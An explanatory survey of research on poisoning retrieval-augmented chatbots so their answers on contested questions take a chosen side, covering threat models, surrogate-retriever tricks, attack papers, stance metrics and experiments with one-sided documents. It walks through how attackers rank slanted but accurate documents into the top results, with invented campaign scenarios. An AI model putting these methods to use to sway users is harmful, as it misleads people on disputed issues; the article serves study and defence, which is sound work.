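# Steering the stance of retrieval-augmented answers on contested topics

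## What it means to steer the stance of a retrieval-augmented answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Chatbots that search the web before replying work this way, as do many specialised assistants in medicine, finance and education. Steering the stance of such an answer means changing which side it takes on a disputed question by changing the documents the system can find. Whoever does this needs no access to the language model and may not need to write anything false.

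*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. A language model on its own stores its knowledge in its parameters, which are hard to inspect and slow to update. Lewis and colleagues connected one to a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words, and showed that replacing the index updates what the system can answer. This is very convenient for the system's operator, but it also gives anyone else who can get text into the index a chance to influence the answers.

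### Retrieval, then writing

Researchers call the pool of documents the corpus. A component called the retriever decides which of them matter for a given question. It converts the question into a long list of numbers, an embedding, and does the same for every document, after training that gives texts on similar matters similar lists. The relevance score of a document is the dot product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. In the notation of Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*,

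$$RM(q,d) = E(q)\cdot E(d)$$

where $q$ is the question, $d$ a document, $E$ the embedding and $RM(q,d)$ the score. The system ranks the documents by score and keeps the $k$ highest, the top-k. It pastes those into the input of the language model (the generator) along with the question. The generator gets nothing else from the corpus, and $k$ is small, only 3 in the *FlippedRAG* experiments.

Suppose a retriever scores five articles for the question "Should people become vegetarian?" An article on emissions from cattle scores 0.83, one on iron and vitamin deficiencies 0.82, an even-handed review 0.81, one on animal suffering 0.80 and one on the price of meat 0.79. The articles on emissions, animal suffering and price favour vegetarianism, and the one on deficiencies opposes it. With $k=3$, the generator receives one article in favour, one against and one in between, and will probably write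 that there are good reasons on both sides. If someone rewords the articles on animal suffering and price so that they score 0.85 and 0.84, the top three all favour vegetarianism, and the answer most likely does too. The article on deficiencies is still in the corpus with the same score, but it now ranks fourth, so the generator doesn't receive it.

Scores this close are realistic. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) points out that two documents with opposing views on a topic may share much of their vocabulary and so land close together in embedding space. A standard retriever ranks documents by topic, without regard to which side they take, so the mix of views in the top-k is somewhat accidental unless someone has arranged it.

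The generator draws on what it learned in training as well as on the retrieved documents. On one set of factual questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. On disputed questions, a model may have leanings of its own, and if these match the documents, it is hard to tell which produced the answer.

### Fact, tone and side

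People who tamper with a corpus can have quite different aims. One is to plant a wrong fact. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) inserted a few texts that led systems to give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. If a chatbot names the wrong chief executive of a company, anyone can look up the right one.

Tone and side are harder to pin down, and easy to confuse. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text. Stance is the side it takes on a stated question, which can be for, against or neutral. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, had people label more than 4,000 tweets for both. From one of their examples, "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup", a reader can infer that the writer opposes Donald Trump, though the tweet praises Bush and never mentions Trump. In an example from the political-science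 guide *Stance Detection* (2023), a writer is "so excited" to see Trump leave the White House, which is positive in tone but against Trump in stance. Stance also depends on how one puts the question, so the same tweet can be for "legalization of abortion" and against the "pro-life movement".

Stance and tone were only weakly related in *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey that used 4,063 labelled tweets on five topics. About 35% of the "favour" tweets had a positive tone, and Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.12. Tweets are short and often angry, so these figures may not carry over to a chatbot's measured paragraphs. They are enough to show that a tone detector is a poor substitute for a stance detector, since even a calm, courteous answer can firmly take one side.

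In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) targeted the tone of answers. By adding ten passages, 0.04% of the corpus, they raised the share of negative answers from GPT-4 from 0.22% to 72% on questions about Donald Trump, and from 3% to 79% on questions about TikTok. They selected the slanted passages from real news articles because the models tended to resist crudely hostile invented ones. They measured negativity, but an answer can dwell on criticism of a president's immigration policy without taking a position on whether the policy should stay. For this reason, Chen and colleagues class *BadRAG* as an attack on sentiment and their own *FlippedRAG* as an attack on perspectives. The two categories overlap, since an answer that contains only complaints about a phone app more or less amounts to advice against installing it.

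### Why checking each claim does not help

A fact-checker, human or automatic, compares a claim with evidence and returns a verdict. Every sentence in the three pro-vegetarian articles passes this check. Cattle do emit methane, many farm animals do live in cramped conditions, and beans do usually cost less than beef. An answer that summarises the articles accurately passes too. Fact-checking misses what the generator never received, because an omission is not a claim that anyone can mark true or false. One-sidedness is a property of the whole set of documents, so checking each document separately will not reveal it.

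Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this point in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They define stance poisoning as the injection of factually correct but highly one-sided documents to skew the evidence a system retrieves, and so its answers. They assembled 588 such documents on 42 contested topics, meaning subjects on which no single answer is widely accepted. Two annotators checked a sample of 252 and, after a review of the doubtful cases, judged that every document clearly took the intended side and contained verifiable claims supported by its sources. A filter that deleted false documents would therefore have removed none of the sample. The documents pulled the answers of four models from different companies towards the intended side.

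The usual quality scores for these systems do not detect one-sidedness either. Faithfulness, for example, measures whether an answer sticks to the retrieved documents, so an accurate summary of three one-sided articles would get a perfect score.

This argument applies only where the documents are true. Fact-checking remains useful against an attacker who invents studies, and many published attacks add odd strings of text, which are a different kind of evidence of tampering. Checking for omissions is also possible in principle, but the checker would need to judge which positions exist and how much room each deserves, which requires assessing the topic rather than any single sentence. Equal room is not always right. For example, an answer that gave equal room to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead readers.

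### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model is a list of the powers a study grants its attacker. Chen and colleagues' threat model in *FlippedRAG* is typical of work on stance. The attacker can query the system without limit, read its answers, and add or edit a small number of documents. The attacker cannot see or alter the retriever, the generator or the prompt template, which is the fixed set of instructions the operator wraps around each question. Researchers call this a black-box attack, and they call the planted or altered texts poisoned documents. The attacker also knows roughly what people will ask, which is a reasonable assumption for a public controversy.

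An attacker can get a document into the corpus because many systems draw on sources the public can edit, such as Wikipedia, forums and ordinary web pages. The document must also rank in the top k results of a retriever whose scores the attacker cannot see. Attackers commonly use the system's responses to queries to train a surrogate retriever that imitates the hidden one. They then adjust the document until the surrogate ranks it highly, hoping that the real retriever will do the same.

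Studies differ in how much access to the system they assume an attacker has. Xue and colleagues assume the attacker can inspect the retriever, because popular retrievers are free to download, but not the generator. In Yang and colleagues' study, the attacker adds one-sided articles in bulk, which requires neither a surrogate model nor special wording.

Some of these assumptions favor the attacker. An edit has to survive until the system next reads the page. The size of the corpus can also make an attack look smaller than it is. The *FlippedRAG* experiments poisoned between 3 and 10 documents in a corpus of about 500,000, but the collection of contested topics averaged only about 30 passages per topic, and only those compete for the three places. On a subject with thousands of relevant web pages, ten edits might achieve much less.

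Three invented cases illustrate who might try to steer an answer. Before an election, a campaign's volunteers edit a few encyclopedia and forum pages on a rival's immigration plan, adding accurate reports of the plan's costs but not its benefits. A smartwatch maker fills review sites with honest tests of battery life, its competitor's one weakness, so that answers about which watch to buy favor its own. Opponents of a school vaccine mandate publish correct accounts of rare side effects and lawsuits. A parent who asks whether schools should require the vaccine then gets an answer that leans against the mandate but contains no false statements.

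### The aim as a formula

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, write the attacker's aim as

$$\max_{p_{\text{adv}}}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} I\Big(S\big(\text{LLM}(q,\,RM_k(q))\big)=S_t\Big)$$

It reads most easily from the inside out.

- $Q$ is the set of questions on the topic, $|Q|$ is how many there are, and $q$ is any one of them.
- $RM_k(q)$ is the set of $k$ documents that the retriever returns for $q$, drawn from the corpus after the attacker has changed it.
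- $\text{LLM}(q, RM_k(q))$ is the answer that the generator writes from the question and those documents.
- $S(\cdot)$ is the stance of that answer, and $S_t$ is the target stance, the side the attacker wants.
- $I(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not.
- $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the change to the documents, the only thing the attacker controls. "Max" means choosing the change that makes the whole expression as large as possible.

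Adding up the ones and dividing by $|Q|$ gives the share of the topic's questions that the system answers with the target stance. Suppose there are ten questions about vegetarianism and the attacker wants answers in favour. If three answers are in favour before the attack and seven are afterwards, the share rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

The formula gives no partial credit, so an answer that moves from "against" to "neutral" still counts as 0, although a reader might notice the difference. The formula also doesn't account for the answers' original stance, so a system that already favored the attacker's stance would score well without an attack.

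Chen and colleagues use the same expression in *FlippedRAG*, but their $Q$ is a collection of separate controversies. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, $Q$ is a group of related questions on one subject, which is a harder problem because the same altered document has to rank highly for separate questions about children's health, school canteens and the climate. Gong and colleagues also require the changes to preserve the document's original meaning and fluency, so the attacker can't replace it with a list of likely search terms.

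### From search spam to chatbots

Website owners were gaming search rankings long before chatbots existed. The disreputable methods are known as black-hat search engine optimisation, which originally meant tricks such as stuffing pages with popular search words. Search engines later adopted neural networks that compare meanings, but researchers found that a short string of well-chosen text could still move a document far up the results. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) extended this attack from a single search query to a group of queries on the same topic. The aim was still to promote a given document, whatever its opinions.

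Research on steering opinions began with a workshop paper of February 2024, *Research on the Reliability and Fairness of Opinion Retrieval in Public Topics*. Chen, Liu and Liu (2024) trained a classifier to label news articles by their stance towards a headline. They then added machine-generated text to the start of the articles on one side and reranked all the articles. Their best method raised the share of opposing articles in the top five from 30% to about 76%. When they promoted the supporting side instead, the share of supporting articles rose from about 44% to 80%. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the ranking model.

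They also showed the original results to five PhD students and the manipulated results to five others, and asked both groups how credible the news story was on a scale from 1 to 9. On one story, the average rating was 5.8 with the original results and 6.4 with the manipulated ones. On the other, it was 4.8 and 8.2. With five people per group, the smaller difference means little, but the larger one justifies a proper study. Earlier research on whether biased search results can sway voters motivated the work, and they name retrieval with language models as the next step.

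That step took only months. *BadRAG* appeared in June 2024, and in July an overlapping team at Wuhan University, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), published *Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, which became the template for later work. They took more than 80 topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against public policies, and attacked a system that used the top three retrieved passages. They chose questions such as "Should abortion be legal?" because, they argued, fact-checking can correct a wrong answer about who runs a company but is much less useful for questions like these. *FlippedRAG* followed in 2025 with more retrievers and generators, and *Topic-FlipRAG* targeted a whole topic instead of a single question.

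Most of these opinion attacks came from one research group. Yang and colleagues, in Swansea and Xi'an, provide a useful outside check, although they also rely on ProCon documents.

Newer ranking models are still vulnerable. *Led to Mislead* (2026) describes a language model trained to write text that raises a document's rank, and this text also works against rankers built on large language models. The experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that an attacker may not always need such text. They added ordinary one-sided articles, and the retriever picked up enough of them to tilt the answers.

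## How a shift in stance is measured

Researchers test whether poisoned documents have shifted the stance of a system's answers by asking it the same questions before and after the poisoning, labeling the side each answer takes, and comparing the labels. Studies differ at almost every step, so an "average stance variation" of 0.5 may mean quite different things in two papers.

### From a controversy to a pair of labels

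Most studies use ProCon.org because its arguments are already sorted into for and against. For *FlippedRAG*, Chen and colleagues chose 30 of the site's topics at random and asked one question about each. Yang and colleagues asked five questions on each of 42 topics. For *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o write 40 questions per topic as a user would, then removed near-duplicates.

*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses questions further removed from the original controversies. It takes 40 topics from ProCon and Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages, and has a language model list people, events and issues connected with each topic. The paper calls each of these a node and writes one short question for it. Topics have 146 nodes on average, for a total of 5,843 questions.

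Labelling an answer's stance gets harder as the question moves further from the topic. For "Should abortion be legal?", a yes is for and a no is against. But *Topic-FlipRAG* includes the generated question "Opinions on binge-watching trends?" under the topic "Is Binge-Watching Good for You?". That question can't be answered yes or no, so whoever labels the answer must work out what it implies about the topic. In an example from *DiscourseFlip*, the topic is whether there is an AI bubble in the stock market, and one node is Microsoft stock. An answer could be pessimistic about Microsoft's shares without implying anything about a bubble.

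The researchers then collect the answers, which depend partly on the model's settings and instructions. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Topic-FlipRAG* used a temperature of 1, to resemble ordinary use, and *DiscourseFlip* used 0, at which the model always picks the most likely next word. Yang and colleagues told the generator to answer in three to five sentences from the documents alone, and not to refuse. *DiscourseFlip* instructed it to treat the documents as absolute truth, even where they conflict with what the model learned in training. This instruction probably ties the answer's stance to the documents more tightly than in a chatbot that can contradict its sources.

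Finally, a language model, called the judge model, labels each answer as against, neutral or for. The three attack papers write these labels as 0, 1 and 2, while Yang and colleagues use −1, 0 and +1. They also chose a judge from a different model family than the generators, so that it would not label answers from related models.

### Several measures from one set of labels

Suppose an attacker wants answers in favour of vegetarianism, and the judge has labelled the answers to ten questions as follows.

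| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Movement towards the target | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Write $m_i$ for the movement of answer $i$ towards the target and $n$ for the number of questions. (If the attacker wanted answers against vegetarianism, every $m_i$ would change sign.) The opinion manipulation success rate (OMSR) is the share of answers that move at least one step towards the target:

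$$\text{OMSR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(m_i>0)$$

Average stance variation (ASV) comes in two versions. Chen and colleagues average the movements with their signs, and *Topic-FlipRAG* averages their sizes:

$$\text{signed ASV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{absolute ASV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i|$$

Yang and colleagues use a stance score $s$, which describes a single set of answers and can be computed before or after poisoning:

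$$s=\frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q\in Q'} v(a_q)$$

The value $v(a_q)$ is +1 if the answer to question $q$ is for, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is against. $Q'$ is the set of questions that received a usable answer. The score ranges from −1 (every answer is against) to +1 (every answer is for).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OMSR | 4 of 10 answers move towards the target | 40% |
| Signed ASV | (4 − 2) / 10 | 0.2 |
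| Absolute ASV | (4 + 2) / 10 | 0.6 |
| $s$ before | (3 for − 3 against) / 10 | 0 |
| $s$ after | (4 for − 2 against) / 10 | +0.2 |

All of these numbers are correct, but a reader who saw only the 0.6 would think the attack three times as strong as a reader who saw only the 0.2 would.

The OMSR depends on where the answers start, since three of the ten already favoured vegetarianism and could not move closer to the target. It also leaves out the two answers that moved away from the target, and this kind of omission can be misleading. One of the rival attacks that Chen and colleagues tested had an OMSR of 26.7% but a signed ASV of only 0.03. On 30 topics, that means eight answers moved towards the target while others moved away by at least seven steps in total, for a net gain of one step.

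Signed ASV measures only net movement, so different sets of changes can give the same value. One answer switching from against to for, with the other nine unchanged, would also give 0.2. Absolute ASV leaves out direction, so it would still be 0.6 if all six movements had gone against the attacker.

The stance score $s$ can be 0 because every answer is neutral or because half are for and half against. It also describes only one set of answers, so measuring a shift requires the score before poisoning as well as after. When every question has a usable answer, the change in $s$ equals the signed ASV (with its sign reversed if the target is against), which helps in comparing papers. But Yang and colleagues mostly report the distance of $s$ from 0 after poisoning, and an unpoisoned system may not start at 0. Theirs scored +0.043 with their main generator, so measuring from 0 makes little difference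 there. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored +0.318 with documents in favour and only −0.095 with documents against. It may lean towards "for" even without poisoning, but checking this would require its unpoisoned score.

Node coverage, the main measure in *DiscourseFlip*, is the share of nodes whose answers move towards the target. It is really OMSR under another name, so if each of the ten questions stood for a node, coverage would be 40%. Gong and colleagues report it alongside a signed ASV in per cent. They also define a leverage index from $r$, the number of nodes moved divided by the number of documents injected:

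$$\text{DLI}=\max(0,\,1-e^{1-r})\times 100\%$$

Every comparison between attacks uses a budget of ten documents, so the index is only coverage on another scale. On an average topic, coverage of 32.5% is about 47 nodes, which gives $r=4.7$ and an index of about 98%, while coverage of 4.5% is fewer than seven nodes and gives an index of 0.

This makes the index useful for checking the coverage figures, some of which are inconsistent with it. The main results give the older *Topic-FlipRAG* attack coverage of 9.0% for one target stance and 12.8% for the other, while a breakdown by domain gives 13.2% and 20.3% for the same retriever and generator. The index values are identical in both places and fit only the higher pair of coverage figures. *DiscourseFlip* still has higher coverage, at 27.1% and 32.5%, but its lead is smaller than the main results suggest.

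### How much answers move without an attack

Answers to contested questions vary even when nobody has altered the corpus. Chen and colleagues measured this variation by asking a clean system the same questions twice. Across 30 topics, the OMSR was 6.7% (two answers) with two of the generators and 10% (three answers) with the third. Signed ASV was between −0.03 and 0.07.

The paper's attack typically moved 30% to 57% of answers, so noise can't explain most of its effect. The noise estimate is rough, though. If three answers in 30 move, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. With so few topics, small differences between attacks are weak evidence that one works better than another. For one setting, the paper gives the attack's OMSR as 53.3% in one place and 63.3% in another, a difference of three answers.

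Signed ASV stays near 0 in a clean system because random movements in opposite directions cancel, whereas in absolute ASV they add up. *Topic-FlipRAG* reports an absolute ASV of about 0.24 with no attack and 0.49 with the attack. The paper therefore also subtracts the clean figure from the attacked one, which leaves about 0.25.

Subtracting the noise also changes how the attacks compare. With one generator and the target "for", *Topic-FlipRAG* scored 0.49 and an adapted version of *PoisonedRAG* scored 0.34, so the newer attack looked about 1.4 times as strong. Noise had inflated both scores, and subtracting it reduces them to 0.25 and 0.10, which raises the ratio to 2.5.

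Subtracting helps, but absolute values don't separate neatly into noise and effect. If random variation would have moved an answer one step down and the attack moves it one step up, the answer stays where it was and contributes nothing. The subtracted figure therefore tends to understate the attack's effect on individual answers, provided the random variation is the same with and without poisoning. If poisoning makes answers more erratic without favouring either side, the figure still rises. Reporting a signed ASV alongside it would distinguish these cases.

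Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the noise. In one test in *DiscourseFlip*, an adapted *PoisonedRAG* got a poisoned document into the generator's input for only 0.8% of questions, yet its coverage was 4.5%. Of the 5,843 questions, about 47 had a poisoned document in the input, but 262 answers were credited to the attack. More than four fifths of those answers must have been credited for some other reason, such as inconsistent labelling by the judge or small numerical differences between runs. With the other generator, coverage was 5.8% for the same 0.8%. Coverage of about 5% in this set-up is therefore compatible with an attack that has almost no effect.

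### Refusals and blocked answers

Some questions get no stance. The generator may decline to answer, a content filter may block the answer, or the judge may return something that a program can't read. Yang and colleagues exclude all three cases from the stance score and report their counts separately. The scale of 0, 1 and 2 in the attack papers has no label for a refusal, and the nearest one is neutral.

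Counting refusals as neutral puts responses that tell the reader nothing in the same category as answers that explain what each side thinks. It also distorts the measures. If an answer against vegetarianism becomes a refusal after poisoning, and the judge labels the refusal neutral, the OMSR counts the change as a success for the attacker.

Leaving refusals out can mislead too. Suppose the system now refuses the three of the ten questions that it answered "against" before poisoning, and its other seven answers stay the same. Without the refusals, $s$ rises from 0 to +0.43 (three for, none against, out of seven). With the refusals counted as neutral, it rises to +0.3. Yet no answer has changed sides. Comparing only questions with a usable answer both times avoids this problem. On those seven, $s$ is +0.43 before and after, so there is no shift, and the three new refusals are reported separately.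 Yang and colleagues pair their answers in this way when they compare a system with and without their defence.

Usually few answers are missing. Three of the four generators compared lost at most 5 of 210 answers in any test. Gemma lost 18 in one test, 11 to a content filter and 7 to refusals, and scored +0.318 on the remaining 192. Counting the missing answers as neutral would make the score +0.29. It would be about +0.20 if all 18 had been against, and about +0.38 if all had been for. The score therefore stays positive however the missing answers are counted, but its size varies. Such bounds are easy to compute whenever a paper reports the counts.

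Low refusal rates are also weak evidence of how often deployed chatbots would refuse. Yang and colleagues instructed the generators not to refuse, and the *DiscourseFlip* experiments used "abliterated" versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which had been altered to suppress refusals.

### Why to resample whole topics

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change with a different sample of questions. Researchers often compute one with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recompute the measure, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

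This goes wrong if one draws single questions that aren't independent. Five questions about vegetarianism share most of their documents, so if one answer tilts, the others probably do as well. Treating them as five separate pieces of evidence makes the interval too narrow. With $m$ questions per topic and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers on the same topic, $N$ questions carry about as much information as

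$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 210 questions in Yang and colleagues' study would be worth about 70. The penalty grows with the number of questions per topic. In *DiscourseFlip*, with about 146 questions on each of 40 topics, even a correlation of 0.1 would shrink 5,843 questions to fewer than 400.

Yang and colleagues therefore draw 42 whole topics, with all their questions, 5,000 times. At their highest dose of documents in favour, the stance score was +0.373 (interval +0.260 to +0.483). At the lowest dose it was +0.115 (interval +0.014 to +0.215). The lowest-dose interval excludes 0 but includes +0.043, the clean system's score, so it is good evidence that the answers leaned towards "for" but weaker evidence that the poisoning was responsible. The three attack papers give no intervals for their stance measures, so readers have to judge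 how reliable those measures are from the number of topics.

### Whether a judge model recognises a stance

Every measure above depends on the labels. *FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG* both used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and gave its large size as the reason to trust it. Neither paper reports a comparison with human labels.

Yang and colleagues did make one. They sampled 50 answers, had a language model propose a label for each, and had an author review the proposals. Their judge, gpt-5-mini, agreed with the reviewed labels on 45 of the 50. They also give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

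$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported value was 0.85, which corresponds to a chance agreement of about one third, as expected with three roughly equally common labels.

This is encouraging, but the sample is small. With 45 matches in 50, the true agreement could be between about 79% and 96%. The reviewer also saw a model's suggestion first, which may have biased the reference labels towards those models tend to give. All 50 answers came from clean systems, so the test doesn't show how accurately the judge labels answers from poisoned ones. If the judge were more likely to label a forceful, one-sided answer "for", its errors would add to the measured shift instead of averaging out.

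Even random labelling errors can look like shifts in stance. Suppose a judge mislabels one answer in ten, choosing either wrong label with equal probability, and a system gives the same view twice in different words. The judge labels both answers correctly 81% of the time and makes the same mistake twice 0.5% of the time, so the two labels differ in the remaining 18.5%. Half of those differences point towards the target, which produces an OMSR of about 9% even though the stance hasn't changed. Absolute ASV would be 0.19 if all the answers were really neutral and about 0.28 if they all took a side. These figures are close to the noise that *FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG* measured. Some of that noise must come from the generator's own randomness, so their judges may make fewer errors than one in ten. Having several people label a few hundred of the clean and poisoned answers would show how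 much of the noise comes from the judge.

People would not agree perfectly either. Yang and colleagues had two annotators choose the better overall answer in each of 50 pairs, and the two agreed on 60% of them. A judge model, GPT-5.4, agreed with one annotator on 66% and with the other on 68%. People probably agree more often on which side an answer takes, because that question is less vague than which answer is better. Still, a study should report how often its human labellers agree with each other before using their labels to grade a model.

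A judge may also label the wrong property. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write poisoned text for several purposes, including pushing answers for or against a view. They measured success at this with a sentiment classifier, which labels tone. Such a classifier would probably give a negative label to the answer "Second-hand smoke kills bystanders and harms children, so a ban is justified." That answer means yes if the question was "Should smoking be banned in public places?" and no if it was "Should smoking be allowed in public places?", but the label would be the same for both. Hu and colleagues report up to six times the effect of earlier attacks at biasing opinions, which is safest to read as a comparison of tone.

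Classifiers trained on stance can make the same mistake. In Yang and colleagues' study, one labelled the documents retrieved for a question on whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote. Two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting, with words like "condemns" and "disaster", and the classifier marked both as against the machines. *Topic-FlipRAG* distinguishes tone from stance better. It measures the tone of its poisoned documents with a sentiment model and their stance with the judge, and reports the two separately.

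### Even-handedness tests by AI companies

AI companies also measure political lean, but they vary the user's request instead of the documents. In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI scored answers to about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. One of its criteria is asymmetric coverage, which means giving one legitimate side more room than another. The evaluation excludes behaviour involving web search.

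Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A judge model then assesses whether the two replies are equally thorough and willing. Both companies score refusals separately.

Both tests can reveal a model's own leanings, which helps in interpreting a clean baseline, but neither changes the documents the model reads.

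## Experiments that change only which documents the model reads

OpenAI and Anthropic look for political lean by changing what the user asks. In other experiments, researchers keep the question, the retriever, the generator and its instructions the same, change the mix of documents in the corpus, and compare the answers. In the purest version, the documents contain no hidden instructions or wording meant to raise their rank. If the answers then lean towards whichever side gained documents, the added documents must be the cause, because nothing else has changed.

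### Rising doses of one-sided documents

Yang and colleagues ran the fullest version of this experiment in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, published in October 2026. They put their 210 questions on 42 topics to a system with a corpus of about 52,000 documents, including about 30 ProCon arguments per topic. They then made eight altered versions of the corpus by adding two, four, five or seven documents on every topic, either all in favour or all against.

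Their poisoning share counts only the ProCon documents on a topic. If $N_t$ is the original number on topic $t$ and $n$ is the number added, the share is

$$r_t=\frac{n}{N_t+n}$$

Adding seven documents to 30 makes them 7/37 of the total, or 18.9%, which was also the average share across topics at the highest dose. The averages at the lower doses were 6.4%, 11.9% and 14.4%. Even the highest dose was about 0.5% of the whole corpus, most of which is irrelevant to any given topic.

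A language model wrote the added documents by reworking ProCon arguments. They were 45 to 82 words long, with the same median length as the originals (66 words). For the human check, Yang and colleagues drew three documents from each side of each topic, 252 in all.

With no failures in 252, the true failure rate is probably below about 1%. However, the annotators judged whether claims were "supported" by comparing them with the ProCon passages behind them, not with independent evidence, so a claim that repeated a ProCon mistake would also pass. The paper reports only the final verdicts, so it is unclear how many documents looked doubtful at first.

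Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 generated the answers after reading the five highest-ranked documents for each question. The stance score runs from −1 (every answer against) to +1 (every answer for), and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Poisoning share | Added per topic | Score with documents in favour | Score with documents against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 2 | +0.115 (+0.014 to +0.215) | −0.129 (−0.234 to −0.019) | 0.244 |
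| 11.9% | 4 | +0.230 (+0.124 to +0.335) | −0.197 (−0.301 to −0.086) | 0.427 |
| 14.4% | 5 | +0.297 (+0.187 to +0.409) | −0.234 (−0.343 to −0.119) | 0.531 |
| 18.9% | 7 | +0.373 (+0.260 to +0.483) | −0.325 (−0.429 to −0.215) | 0.698 |

The gap between the two scores is useful because it doesn't depend on the clean system's starting stance. Even at the lowest dose, two documents per topic, the two scores' intervals don't overlap, so the documents' direction already mattered. The gap grows with each increase in dose, as one would expect if the documents are causing the shift. A gap of 0.698 would result if about 35% of answers switched from against to for when the attacker changed sides, or if about 70% moved one step on the stance scale.

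At every dose, the documents against moved the score further from the clean score of +0.043 than the documents in favour did. At the lowest dose, the shifts were 0.172 and 0.072 respectively. This difference supports only weak conclusions, because the clean answers came from an earlier run and the paper does not record the exact model version that produced them.

At the highest dose, the generator's five documents included an average of 1.74 injected ones in the "in favour" corpus and 1.42 in the "against" corpus. If each document in favour counts as +1, each document against counts as −1, and the genuine documents cancel out, the five documents had an average stance of +0.35 (1.74/5) in the first corpus and −0.28 in the second. The answers scored +0.37 and −0.33. The paper does not test whether the genuine documents cancel out, but if they roughly do, the answers leaned about as far as the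 documents did.

### The same documents with other generators

Yang and colleagues repeated the highest dose with four generators from other companies, using the same questions and retrieved documents. In the table below, the midpoint is the average of the two scores, and the Claude row repeats the result from the dose experiment.

| Generator | Documents in favour | Documents against | Gap | Midpoint |
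|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 | −0.03 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 | +0.11 |

Four of the five models have similar gaps, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to one company's training. Gemma's gap is about half as large, almost entirely because the documents against moved its stance only slightly below zero (interval −0.188 to 0.000). The experiment doesn't show why, but there were too few refusals and blocked answers to account for a difference this large.

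The midpoint roughly estimates the stance a model would take if the two sets of documents influenced it equally. Slightly more of the documents in favour reached the generator, so even a model with no lean could plausibly have a midpoint of about +0.03. The midpoints for Llama and Gemma are somewhat higher. This may reflect a general tendency to say yes rather than a political position, since the 42 topics cover many kinds of proposals.

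### Selecting passages by a score for one-sidedness

Yang and colleagues decided which side each document should take, whereas Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, used a calculation to select the one-sided material. Their attacker can add passages to the corpus but can't see or edit existing ones, and needs no knowledge of the topic.

The attacker first has a language model write eight passages on a question, each from a different viewpoint. One can picture the embeddings of these passages as points in a space with many dimensions. A standard method called principal component analysis finds the direction in which the eight points are most spread out:

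$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{polar}}=\underset{\|\mathbf{u}\|=1}{\arg\max}\ \text{Var}(\mathbf{E}\,\mathbf{u})$$

Here $\mathbf{E}$ is the table of eight embeddings, $\mathbf{u}$ is a candidate direction, and $\text{Var}$ measures how widely the points are spread along it. The polarization score (PS) of any passage $d$ is its position along the chosen direction:

$$PS(d)=\mathbf{u}_{\text{polar}}^{\top}E(d)$$

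All eight passages address the same question, so Wu and Saxena expect them to differ most in which side they take. Suppose the passages are about carbon rules and score from −0.4 to +0.5, with those that present both sides near the middle. The attacker picks the passage at one end as an example, has the language model write ten more like it, and discards any whose scores are too different. The scores don't show which end is "for", so an attacker who prefers one side has to read the passages at both ends and choose.

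To check the score, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 questions along a seven-point scale from strongly opposed to strongly supportive. Within each question, the score's ranking of the passages closely matched GPT-5.2's, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is encouraging, but each question had only seven passages and a language model supplied the ratings. The method would also go wrong on a question where authors differ more in subject or style than in their conclusions.

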